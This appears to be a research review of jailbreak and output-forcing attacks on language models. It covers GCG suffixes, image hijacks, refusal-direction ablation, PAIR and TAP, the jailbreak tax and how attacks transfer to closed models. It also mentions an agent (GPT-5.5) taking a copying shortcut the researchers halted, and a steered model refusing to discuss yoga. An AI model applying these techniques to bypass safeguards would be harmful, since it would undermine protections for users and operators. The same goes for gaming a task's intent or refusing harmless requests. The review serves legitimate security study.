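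Later searches do much better than 8 to 1. GCG's 20-token prompts forced strings averaging about 16 tokens from Vicuna in most cases, a ratio near 1.25 to 1. More computation doesn't seem to be the reason, since an eight-token attack in Fort's experiment took 8 × 50,000 = 400,000 trials, compared with GCG's 256,000. But Fort's search tried every possible first token, kept the best and never returned to that position, so it chose the first token before the other seven had been changed. GCG can revisit any position at any step.

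The tests also differ in other ways that favour GCG. Its targets were English sentences, in which each word partly predicts the next, while Fort's were random tokens. Vicuna is a chat model about a hundred times larger than Fort's model, and presumably much better at picking up a fragment of an instruction or copying part of its prompt. Fort's attack tokens also came at the start of a 40-token random passage, so the rest of the passage separated them from the target. The published numbers don't show how much each difference matters, so the 8-to-1 ratio is best read as a result for one simple search on one tiny model.

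### Exact text from an image

Models that accept pictures turn them into vectors and place them in the same sequence as the text. This gives an attacker almost as much control as in Fort's first experiments, because a pixel, unlike a word, can change by a small amount. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) tested this on LLaVA, an open model built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They optimised a single image to make the model answer any request with the same sentence, which invited the user to download a guide from the attacker's website. They then tested the image on 1,000 instructions that the optimisation had not used, and counted only exact matches, ignoring spaces at either end.

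The attack succeeded 94% of the time when each colour value could change by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, a difference that is hard to see. The success rate was 99% with a limit of 8 and 0% with a limit of 2. A square patch covering 7% of the image worked 95% of the time if it stayed in one place. If its position could vary, as it might on a web page, the patch had to cover about half the image.

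The researchers also trained images to make the model write an email command with the attacker's address as recipient and the user's own message as the body. This worked up to 96% of the time with small changes to the image and 100% of the time with no limit on the changes. It was harder than forcing a fixed sentence, and with the 7% patch it worked 4% of the time. Bailey and colleagues suggest it was harder because the model must reproduce a template perfectly while filling it with text that changes each time.

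They ran GCG on the same model for comparison, with 32 tokens, the number LLaVA uses for an image. GCG got harmful requests answered 82% of the time but forced the exact sentence only 13.5% of the time, and never produced a correct email command. Most of its failures on the sentence contained the right words followed by extra tokens. A phishing link would probably still work with extra tokens after it, so 13.5% may understate the danger. The 13.5% also isn't comparable with GCG's 88% on Vicuna, where each target had its own string and the attacker wrote the whole message, because here one string had to work after any request.

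The images did not transfer between LLaVA and BLIP-2, another model. Those optimised on either one worked 0% of the time on the other. An image optimised on LLaVA and a third model together succeeded 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on the third model, but never on BLIP-2. Its loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4, but this made no difference to the output.

### AI agents improve the search

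By 2026, GCG had dozens of variants. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to write better ones. In the main test, each target was a sequence of 10 tokens drawn at random, and the attack was a 15-token input with no other text around it. Random targets have no grammar or meaning for a method to exploit, so they mostly test how well it searches.

The researchers gave the agent, Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of 33 earlier methods. It wrote a new method, ran it on a cluster of GPUs, read the result and tried again, for 100 experiments without human involvement. It worked against three open models in turn. The researchers also used standard software to tune the settings of the 25 best earlier methods, with 100 trials each. They then measured the loss, where lower is better, on new random targets, with two more models that the agent had never worked on.

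| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B (new) | Llama-3-8B (new) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, as published | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| Best earlier method after tuning | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Opus 4.6's version 82 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The average clearly improved, but most of the gain came from Qwen and Llama 3. On Llama 2, the agent's method was no better than the original GCG, even though the agent ran 44 of its 100 experiments on that model.

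These are losses, so they don't show how often the model produced all ten tokens exactly. The values appear to be averages per token, since guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 and the weakest methods scored between about 12 and 25. If so, version 82 gave a typical target token a probability of about 0.76 on Qwen and about 0.01 on Llama 2. Under greedy decoding, many of the Qwen targets probably came out in full, but few of the Llama 2 targets could have.

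It would have been easier to have the model copy the target. With 15 tokens to force 10, an attacker has room for the whole target and a short instruction to repeat it, and *Claudini* notes that this makes the task achievable in principle. Of the four agents tested, only GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, found this method. Within eight attempts it began putting the target into the starting input, which reached a loss of 0.04 on new Qwen targets, the lowest of any agent's method. This shortcut would work well for an attacker, but the researchers wanted better search algorithms, so they told the agent to stop and left the shortcut out of the main comparison.

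The agents built the winning algorithms mostly by combining parts of earlier methods and tuning their settings. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, independently arrived at the same combination. It starts with weighted mixtures of tokens, which gradients can adjust smoothly, and gradually narrows each mixture to a single token. Access to earlier work helped a great deal. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss on the Qwen training targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. The researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

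They then tried the new algorithms on a more realistic task, attacking Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open model trained to resist prompt injection. In each of 50 cases, the user gave an ordinary instruction, such as to rewrite an email, and the accompanying material contained an injection. The attack succeeded if the model output "Hacked" instead of doing the task. With full access to the weights, the algorithms optimised a separate 20-token suffix for each case. The best algorithms from Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded in every case, and the best tuned earlier method succeeded in 82%. Neither the model nor the task had been used to develop the algorithms.

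The attacks here combined search with copying. The injections already contained a plain order to print the word, so the model could copy it from the prompt, and only its training to ignore such orders prevented this. Several of the optimised suffixes included readable fragments that repeated the order. GPT-5.5's copying shortcut, which was very effective on random tokens, did worse on this task than the best tuned earlier method. That makes sense, since another copy of the word does nothing to overcome the model's training.

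The researchers measured the 100% figure by feeding the suffixes to the model directly as tokens. Some suffixes may turn into different tokens when they are written out as text and tokenized again, so an attacker who can only paste text into a document couldn't rely on those.

One short word is also a weak test of exact control because it is only a token or two long, while an unfamiliar web address or account number may take ten or more. Fifty successes in fifty cases are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 94%. If each token had a 94% chance of being correct, a ten-token address would come out right only 54% of the time.

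## How refusals are broken, and why the looser target is usually easier

Breaking a refusal by search is mostly output forcing on a small scale. The attacker forces the first few words of an agreeing reply and lets the model write the rest. Zou and colleagues used GCG to find a suffix that, when placed after the harmful request, made the model most likely to begin with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request.

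The target restates the request, which keeps the reply on the task. If the target were "Sure" alone, the search might find a suffix with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke, which also makes "Sure" likely. A restatement is also easy to write for any new request, so Zou and colleagues could add up the losses for 25 requests and search for one suffix that worked on all of them.

The attacker is relying on a product of two probabilities. For a prompt x:

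P(useful answer | x) ≥ P(agreeing opening | x) × P(useful answer | x, agreeing opening)

The left side can be larger because some useful answers begin in other ways. The search optimizes only the first factor, so the attack depends on the second already being high.

### Why the opening carries so much weight

Refusals usually begin with the same few words. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2's 7B chat model began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the model's safety came from those words. They took base models, which have had no refusal training, and supplied the first words of a refusal as the start of each reply. Without this opening, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. The rate fell to 16% when the reply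 began with "I cannot" and to 2% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". Web text that begins with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions, and the base model had learned that pattern. Refusal training can therefore get most of its visible effect by making a few opening words likely.

To test this, Qi and colleagues ran the chat and base versions of each model over the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at every token. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens but much less after that. The chat models' rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer's opening tokens. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate from 1.5% to 88% in six steps and changed its predictions for the opening tokens most.

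They trace this shallowness to the training data. People don't naturally write example replies that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never goes on to produce harmful text that would be penalized.

More recent work supports this account but suggests that the problem is fixable. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful replies. The model's internal state at those tokens indicated the harm more clearly the longer the reply had run, while its state at the ordinary words indicated it only weakly. The model apparently detects the harm but continues the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, at positions 20 to 100 of a reply, a different training schedule suppressed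 harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training.

### One direction, or several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal inside the network. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers averaged the activations just after the instruction for 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a candidate direction for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that best controlled refusals on separate examples. If r is that direction, scaled to length one, this formula removes it from an activation v:

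v′ = v − (r · v) r

Removing the direction at every layer and token eliminated most refusals in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Adding the direction caused refusals, and one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Anyone with the weights can make the removal permanent, for less than $5 of computing on a 70-billion-parameter model. Among the largest models of each family, the edit changed scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by at most 1.5 percentage points. After the edit, Llama 2's 7B model gave harmful answers in 80% of cases without its default system prompt, but in only 23% when Arditi and colleagues kept the prompt. Something besides this direction was apparently still preventing harmful answers.

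The direction also helps explain why adversarial suffixes work. In a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, harmful instructions activated it strongly, even with a random suffix attached. An optimised suffix reduced the activation to about the level seen with harmless instructions. The parts of the network that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. This result comes from one suffix on one small model, but it fits well with what Qi and colleagues found, because the refusal signal is present just before the reply begins, when the model settles on its opening words.

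Researchers have since found more than one such direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026) extracted directions for 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet adding any of the directions had almost the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused 30% to 50% of the requests it should decline for other reasons.

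*Minionese* (2026) summarises two further results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. "A single direction" therefore seems too simple a description of how models store refusal, though it is a better description of how easily someone with the weights can switch safety refusals off.

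### Models that reason first

All of this concerns models that start answering at once. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it begins its visible reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) studied four open reasoning models on 1,946 prompts, with five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. Answers that shared a chain agreed much more than answers that shared only a prompt, so these models don't settle every refusal before they start reasoning.

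In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs), the first sentence of reasoning could decide the outcome. For one request about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 runs when its reasoning began with the observation that someone was asking for instructions. It complied almost every time when the reasoning began as if it were working out the problem for itself. The researchers had picked prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the chain of thought, so this is not typical of all requests. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about its safety policies, the outcome was determined more gradually.

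Removing a refusal direction made all four models more compliant, but less reliably than in models that don't reason. It also typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a different weak point, at the end of a model's reasoning. They trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. Disabling 3% of the attention heads, which move information between tokens, reduced attack success to below 10%. Better-aligned models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

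In some reasoning models, refusal therefore still depends on a short stretch of text, though it may now be at the start or the end of the reasoning. Explicit safety training seems to reduce the problem. Both studies used only open-weight models, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

### When agreeing is not enough

An agreeing opening doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Thompson and Sklar (2024) found in *FLRT* that Llama 2 and Phi-3 often produced the forced opening and then retracted it. In one example, the model promised a step-by-step guide and, in the same sentence, began explaining that it could not provide one. The token-forcing loss can be almost zero even then, because the model has written the exact target text.

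They found that the search often rediscovered copying, putting part of the target opening into the prompt for the model to repeat. This easily lowers the loss but does nothing to prevent the refusal that follows.

The choice of opening also matters. For one harmful request, Llama 3's 8B model gave "Here" a probability of 4 in a million as its first word, and "Sure" a probability of 8 in a quadrillion. "Here" was 500 million times more likely, so targeting "Sure" makes the search much harder for no benefit.

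Thompson and Sklar fine-tuned a copy of the target model on 2,500 harmful replies so that it no longer refused, then had it start answering the request. After forcing the first few tokens, they searched for a prompt that made the original model's predictions, or its internal activations, resemble the copy's along the rest of that answer. The copy's answers fit how the original model usually writes, and the search doesn't have to guarantee any exact wording. The method worked on more than 93% of harmful requests for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna.

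Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, abandoned the fixed target altogether. They let a judge model score each reply y for harmfulness, from 0 to 1, and looked for the prompt with the highest expected score:

maximise over x: sum of p(y | x) × score(y) over all y

If the score were 1 for replies in the target set and 0 for all others, this sum would equal the attacker's chance of success as defined earlier. They estimated it from up to four replies at a time: an agreeing opening, a random sample, the greedy reply and, once the attack had produced one, a harmful reply. Each step favours prompt changes that make replies with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. The older method is a special case that uses only the agreeing opening.

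They tested both objectives with GCG on 200 harmful requests, and the new one did better on every model.

| Model | Agreeing opening | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

Success rates with the agreeing opening were low partly because the objective was poor, rather than because the model was robust. Some successful replies began with a refusal and then gave the answer anyway, so the opening words don't always determine what follows.

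### Getting a model to write the attack

Two methods from 2023 need no gradients and produce prompts that people can read. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge classifies the reply as a jailbreak or not. If it isn't one, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the judge's result, and writes a new prompt. The prompts use approaches such as role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. The standard setup runs 30 of these conversations with up to three attempts each.

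PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna, using about ten queries per success. GCG succeeded on 56%, using about 256,000 trial prompts per request. PAIR succeeded on 48% of requests to GPT-4, but on only 4% to Llama 2 and none to Claude 2. These figures depend on the judge, Llama Guard, which Chao and colleagues chose because it rarely labelled a harmless reply a jailbreak. When compared with human annotators, Llama Guard missed 47% of real jailbreaks, so the true success rates may be higher.

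*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which adds branching. The attacker model writes several variations of each prompt, an evaluator model discards those unlikely to work, and the target answers the rest. The evaluator then scores the replies and keeps only the highest-scoring prompts for the next round. TAP succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with about 29 queries each, compared with 60% and 38 queries for the best earlier method. Removing branching cut its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, the rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but TAP needed nearly twice as many queries.

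TAP scores replies from 0 to 10, where 10 means success (*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, 2026). A vague or partial answer can therefore earn a middling score, and the search can build on the prompt that produced it. If only one exact string counted, nearly every attempt would score zero, and the search would be choosing prompts almost at random. An attacker could give partial credit for partly correct strings, but a prompt that gets half the characters right may be no closer to producing the whole target string.

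A judge that accepts many answers doesn't always give useful guidance. Geisler and colleagues found that their judge's scores were nearly always close to 0 or 1. To get intermediate scores, they also scored the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of each reply. PAIR's judge gives only a yes or no, so its attacker model has to rely on the wording of the replies.

Exact targets do have an advantage for an attacker with the model's weights. The token-forcing loss shows small improvements even when every output is still wrong, and a loss near zero means the attack has succeeded, whereas a model pushed into starting a compliant answer may still retract it.

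### The 2023 comparison

Zou and colleagues ran their exact-string test alongside a looser one, in which any reasonable attempt by the model to carry out a harmful request counted as a success. They used the same models and search methods for both tests and optimised separate tokens for each attack.

| Model | Method | Exact string | Any attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 99% |
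| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% |

Breaking refusals was far easier than forcing an exact output with AutoPrompt, the weaker search method. With GCG, the difference was much smaller on Vicuna and disappeared on Llama 2.

On Llama 2, the looser target was tested with a prompt less favourable to the attacker, so the 57% and 56% don't show that the two tasks were equally hard. In the string test, the 20 optimised tokens were the attacker's whole message, so nothing in it had to look harmful. For the looser target, they followed a plainly worded harmful request, the sort of text that Llama 2 had learned to refuse.

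The 56% was also far from the best possible result. When Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix for 25 requests together, it worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2. A suffix that works on many requests also works on each of them individually, so the search for individual suffixes was missing successful attacks. The strings were harmful text, so we can learn little from these results about forcing a harmless one.

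### Is a larger target always easier?

The argument that a larger target set is easier to hit has three premises:

1. Every output that meets the strict criterion also meets the loose one.
2. The attacker can use the same prompts in both cases.
3. The attacker's search works at least as well with the loose criterion.

The first two guarantee that the best prompt for the loose criterion succeeds at least as often as the best prompt for the strict one. The third is needed because an attacker can use only the prompts the search finds.

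The first premise holds when we compare one particular harmful answer with any useful answer to the same request, but not when we compare an attacker's web address with instructions for a weapon, since neither set of outputs contains the other. The second premise fails for the 2023 comparison because the two tests allowed different prompts. The third usually holds, since an attacker who can hit a strict target can still do so when the criterion loosens. But a search guided by a poor proxy for the loose criterion can miss easy successes, as happened with the agreeing opening on Llama 3.

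When the first premise fails, a model's training to refuse can matter much more than how many outputs would count as a success. A chatbot will readily name the capital of France, which has only one correct answer, but will normally refuse a request for weapon instructions, even though millions of different answers would be useful.

Restricting the answer format can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous questions. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares open-ended and multiple-choice prompts on questions about hazardous knowledge and finds that requiring a single-letter answer suppresses refusal. One plausible reason is that a one-letter reply leaves no room for the usual opening of a refusal. A letter also reveals much less than a full explanation.

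The looser target should be easier to hit when the content is equally forbidden and the attacker has the same freedom, and AutoPrompt's results strongly suggest that it is. We can't conclude from this whether a harmful answer is easier to get than a harmless exact string.

### What a broken refusal yields

A reply can avoid refusing and still be useless. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured how often this happens. It is hard to check whether weapon instructions are correct, so they made models refuse questions with known answers. They told or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse biology or maths, and they reworded school maths problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse them. They then broke the refusals and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost, counting only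 replies that were not refusals:

tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. On school maths, PAIR reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy by up to 91%, which would take it from 94% of answers correct to about 8%. Filling the prompt with examples of the model answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy very little. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got past more than 99% of refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%. An attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model would lose. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, did no better than the smaller ones.

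If only correct answers are useful, the target set is much smaller than the set of all non-refusals. Studies that count any reply that doesn't refuse as a success can therefore make refusal-breaking look easier than it is.

Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its accuracy on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every set than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

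This result may not contradict the earlier finding that larger models fare no better, because the attacks were different. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, and weaker models often failed to decode it. None of the 28 needed another model to write it, so the set excluded PAIR and TAP, which had some of the highest jailbreak taxes in 2025. Attacks that rewrite the request may still make strong models' answers worse.

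The loss also depended on the task, averaging 12% across all the models on questions that mostly test recall and 22% on those that need the most reasoning. Picking the right option from a list is also easier than carrying out a long procedure. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test on an agentic task, using a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful. A subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average.

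## Attacking a model whose weights are hidden

Most of the searches described so far need the model's weights, which the companies behind the strongest models keep private. An outside attacker has to develop the attack on an open model and try it on the closed one, or work from whatever the closed model's replies reveal. Attacks transferred from open models have had uneven success at breaking refusals and have almost never forced exact strings. Forcing an exact string becomes much easier once the attacker can find out how likely the closed model is to produce a given text.

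### Borrowed suffixes

In 2023, Zou and colleagues made two suffixes using Vicuna models and a third using both Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models. They tested the suffixes on commercial models with 388 harmful requests.

| What followed the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 0.0% |
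| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 1.8% |
| All three joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 1.3% |
| Any of these, tried in turn | 86.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% |

The last row describes an attacker who can try four times. The paper's introduction gives the top rate as 84%, a little below its detailed results. No single short suffix worked on even half of the requests to either GPT model. Joining the three suffixes raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the message and asked for clarification. Claude's chat website seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model, which may explain part of the low figure for Claude 2.

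Longer searches could make transfer worse. In a 500-step search, success on the closed models rose during the first half and then began to fall, while the loss on the open models levelled off. The search was apparently fitting the suffix to quirks of the models used to make it.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tried the same method on 13 open models. They used a more varied set of requests, since 25 of the original ones mentioned bombs, and judged the replies with a classifier instead of searching them for standard refusal phrases. They also subtracted the share of requests that each model answered without a suffix from the share it answered with one.

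The researchers reproduced the success on GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Transfer among the open models was patchy, and it was worst on models that had gone through preference training, with an average gain of zero on the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. Suffixes made on Llama 2's 7B model failed on its 13B model, and vice versa. Models that had learned to refuse from example replies alone were much easier to break. All these tests used the same requests that the suffixes were made on, which should have favoured the attacker.

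Some of these failures come from the search. Suffixes made directly on Llama 2's 13B model raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 points on average, so there was little success to transfer. Meade and colleagues claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that they can't exist. A later version of the paper has the milder title *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*.

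More recent papers also report low transfer rates. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that transferred GCG suffixes worked 15.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 17% on GPT-4. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes from Llama 3.2, the better-aligned model, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama. Hofer and colleagues used a small Qwen model to make suffixes that hijack agents. These worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

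Attackers may be able to improve on this by using a wider mix of source models. GCG can easily combine gradients from several models only if they share a tokenizer, which mostly limits it to closely related models. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) describes a search that needs only the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. This search matches gradient-based methods and can simultaneously attack models with different tokenizers.

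### Exact strings do not transfer

In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) optimised prompts to make one open model output exactly the 574 harmful strings collected by Zou and colleagues, then tried the prompts unchanged on another open model. They transferred prompts from Vicuna 13B to Vicuna 7B, and from Vicuna 7B to Vicuna 13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B. The success rate was 0% for all four pairs, even between the two sizes of Vicuna.

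The researchers also adapted AutoDAN, a jailbreak method that evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. One version made Vicuna 7B output 1 of the 574 strings, and the other forced none. AutoDAN could measure the loss on Vicuna itself, so this wasn't a transfer test. Its prompts were also longer, at about 70 tokens compared with 20 for the other methods. Its failure shows that a search that breaks refusals well can be nearly useless for forcing exact text, even with better access. However, the researchers ran AutoDAN with its default settings, which allowed a shorter search than their own method had.

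### Why narrow targets transfer worse

Hayase and colleagues point to a parallel with image classifiers. An attacker can alter a photo of a cat so that one classifier mislabels it, and the same alteration often makes other classifiers mislabel it too. But if the attacker needs one particular wrong label, such as "toaster", an alteration that produces it in one classifier rarely produces it in another. With 1,000 possible labels, 999 are wrong, and only one of those is the attacker's choice. The same alteration may make one classifier output "toaster" and another "lampshade".

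To force an exact string of text, the attacker has to get every token right. Suppose, for illustration, that a suffix borrowed from another model has an 80% chance at each step of making the attacker's token the most likely one. A two-token opening would then come out right 64% of the time, and a 16-token string only about 3% of the time. An attacker who wants any useful answer doesn't need even the two-token opening, as long as the model doesn't refuse.

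In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GCG on Llama 3 to find a prompt that forced a reply beginning with a set phrase. The same prompt also produced a harmful reply from Llama 2, but as an article with a title and an introduction. The attack therefore transferred if any harmful reply counts as success, but not if the reply must begin with the set phrase.

The paper also shows how small the differences between models can be. When told to follow a set phrase with "Step 1", Llama 3 tends to use two line breaks and bold type, while Llama 2 tends to use one line break and plain type. The layout doesn't matter to a jailbreaker, but an attempt to force an exact string fails if even one line break is missing.

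Yang and colleagues describe transfer in terms of sets of prompts. A prompt found on model A transfers to model B only if it is in both the set that works on A and the set that works on B. Requiring an exact output shrinks both sets, but their overlap can shrink much faster because many of the remaining prompts work only through some peculiarity of A.

### When the prompt spells out the target

If narrowness alone prevented transfer, a prompt that plainly asked for an exact text would transfer badly too. Yang and colleagues tested something close to this. They wrote the target opening into the prompt, told the model to start its reply with it, and used GCG to find 100 more tokens that would make the model comply. Separately, they computed the loss on only the first few tokens of the opening. The table shows success rates for attacks made on Llama 3 8B, averaged over seven other models.

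| Version of the attack | Llama 3 8B | Average of other models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, slightly improved | 31.5% | 18.4% | 46.8% | 5.8% |
| Loss on the first tokens only | 25.8% | 14.1% | 35.0% | 1.3% |
| Opening written into the prompt | 51.0% | 44.8% | 63.2% | 10.7% |
| Both changes | 85.2% | 50.3% | 72.2% | 13.5% |

Most of the improvement in transfer came from writing the opening into the prompt. Loosening the loss helped only when combined with that change. With both changes, the models that answered reliably began with the exact opening the attacker had chosen. Transfer and control improved together, which is hard to explain if narrow targets are inherently bad at transferring.

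A better explanation is that a prompt's success on other models depends on whether it contains the target text in a form they can use. An unreadable string that makes Vicuna write a certain sentence doesn't, because it relies on details of Vicuna's weights that differ in other models. A written instruction includes the sentence itself, which any competent model can read and copy, so an unfamiliar web address transfers nearly as well as a common word.

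The suffixes that transferred in 2023 partly fit this explanation. Zou and colleagues noticed that one of theirs contained a fairly readable request to repeat the first sentence with "Sure" in front, which is close to the search's objective. They had the impression that using several models and requests made such readable fragments more common, but they didn't measure it.

However, a model may still not follow an instruction it can read. Even with both changes, the attack worked on only 13.5% of requests to GPT-4 and 21% of those to Llama 2. The hijacking suffixes that failed on GPT-5 surrounded a plainly written instruction that included the exact values, so missing information doesn't explain the failure. Readable attacks also don't always transfer. Hofer and colleagues cite a 2026 public competition in which 95 attacks that worked on Qwen failed on every closed model. When the target is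 written plainly, the main obstacle is whatever training the model has had against following such instructions, and it matters little whether the attacker needs a specific address or would accept any address.

A recent attack on agents can be read the same way. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) optimise strings that lead an agent to choose the attacker's tool. The strings get the model to begin its reasoning with a short set phrase, such as one about a decoding error that the attacker's tool claims to fix. The researchers assume the attacker has no access to the victim's model and report that the strings transfer across models. The attacker wants one exact choice, but the tool's name and stated purpose are already in the agent's prompt, so the optimised string only has to draw attention to them.

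### Images

Optimised images are hard to transfer to other models because they usually contain no readable instruction. The images that Bailey and colleagues made to force exact sentences never worked on models other than those used to make them. Images made to break refusals transfer little better, so the narrowness of the exact-sentence targets may not explain the failure.

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models that accept images. They optimised single images to make a model answer many different harmful requests. Every image worked on the model it was made for, usually within 500 optimisation steps, but none worked on any other model, even one with the same language model or image-processing component.

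Optimising one image against eight models at once took about as many steps as optimising it against one. The image worked on all eight but on none outside the group. With text, attacking several models together is the standard way to improve transfer to other models.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions in which an image would transfer. They built models from identical starting weights and changed one detail of the training. Another model rated how harmful and useful the replies were. When the only change was added training data, the image raised these ratings from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original model. When they split the training into two stages, the image stopped working. Further training on the same data also weakened it. An image made on eight close relatives of the target did nearly as well as a direct attack, except where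 the target had gone through two-stage training. An outside attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

These attacks aimed for any harmful and useful answer and still failed to transfer, so a broad target doesn't guarantee transfer. The attacks that force exact sentences and the image jailbreaks both use inputs that work through the internal details of particular models. The researchers report that they failed despite serious efforts, but they don't claim that transferable images are impossible.

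### Asking the target for probabilities

Hayase and colleagues avoided the transfer problem by searching on the closed model itself. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Query (GCQ), keeps a list of the best prompts found so far. It takes the best one, generates thousands of variants, each with one token changed, and uses a small open model to pick out the most promising. It then queries the closed model to find how likely each of those is to produce the target.

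The open model only filters candidates, so it can be a fairly poor substitute for the target. With Vicuna 13B as the filter, GCQ forced exact strings from Vicuna 7B 38.8% of the time, compared with 0% for pure transfer between the same two models. When Vicuna 7B filtered its own candidates, the rate was 79.1%. On Vicuna 7B, a version of the attack with no open model needed about 30% fewer queries than the original GCG, which suggests that gradients contribute less to these searches than one might expect.

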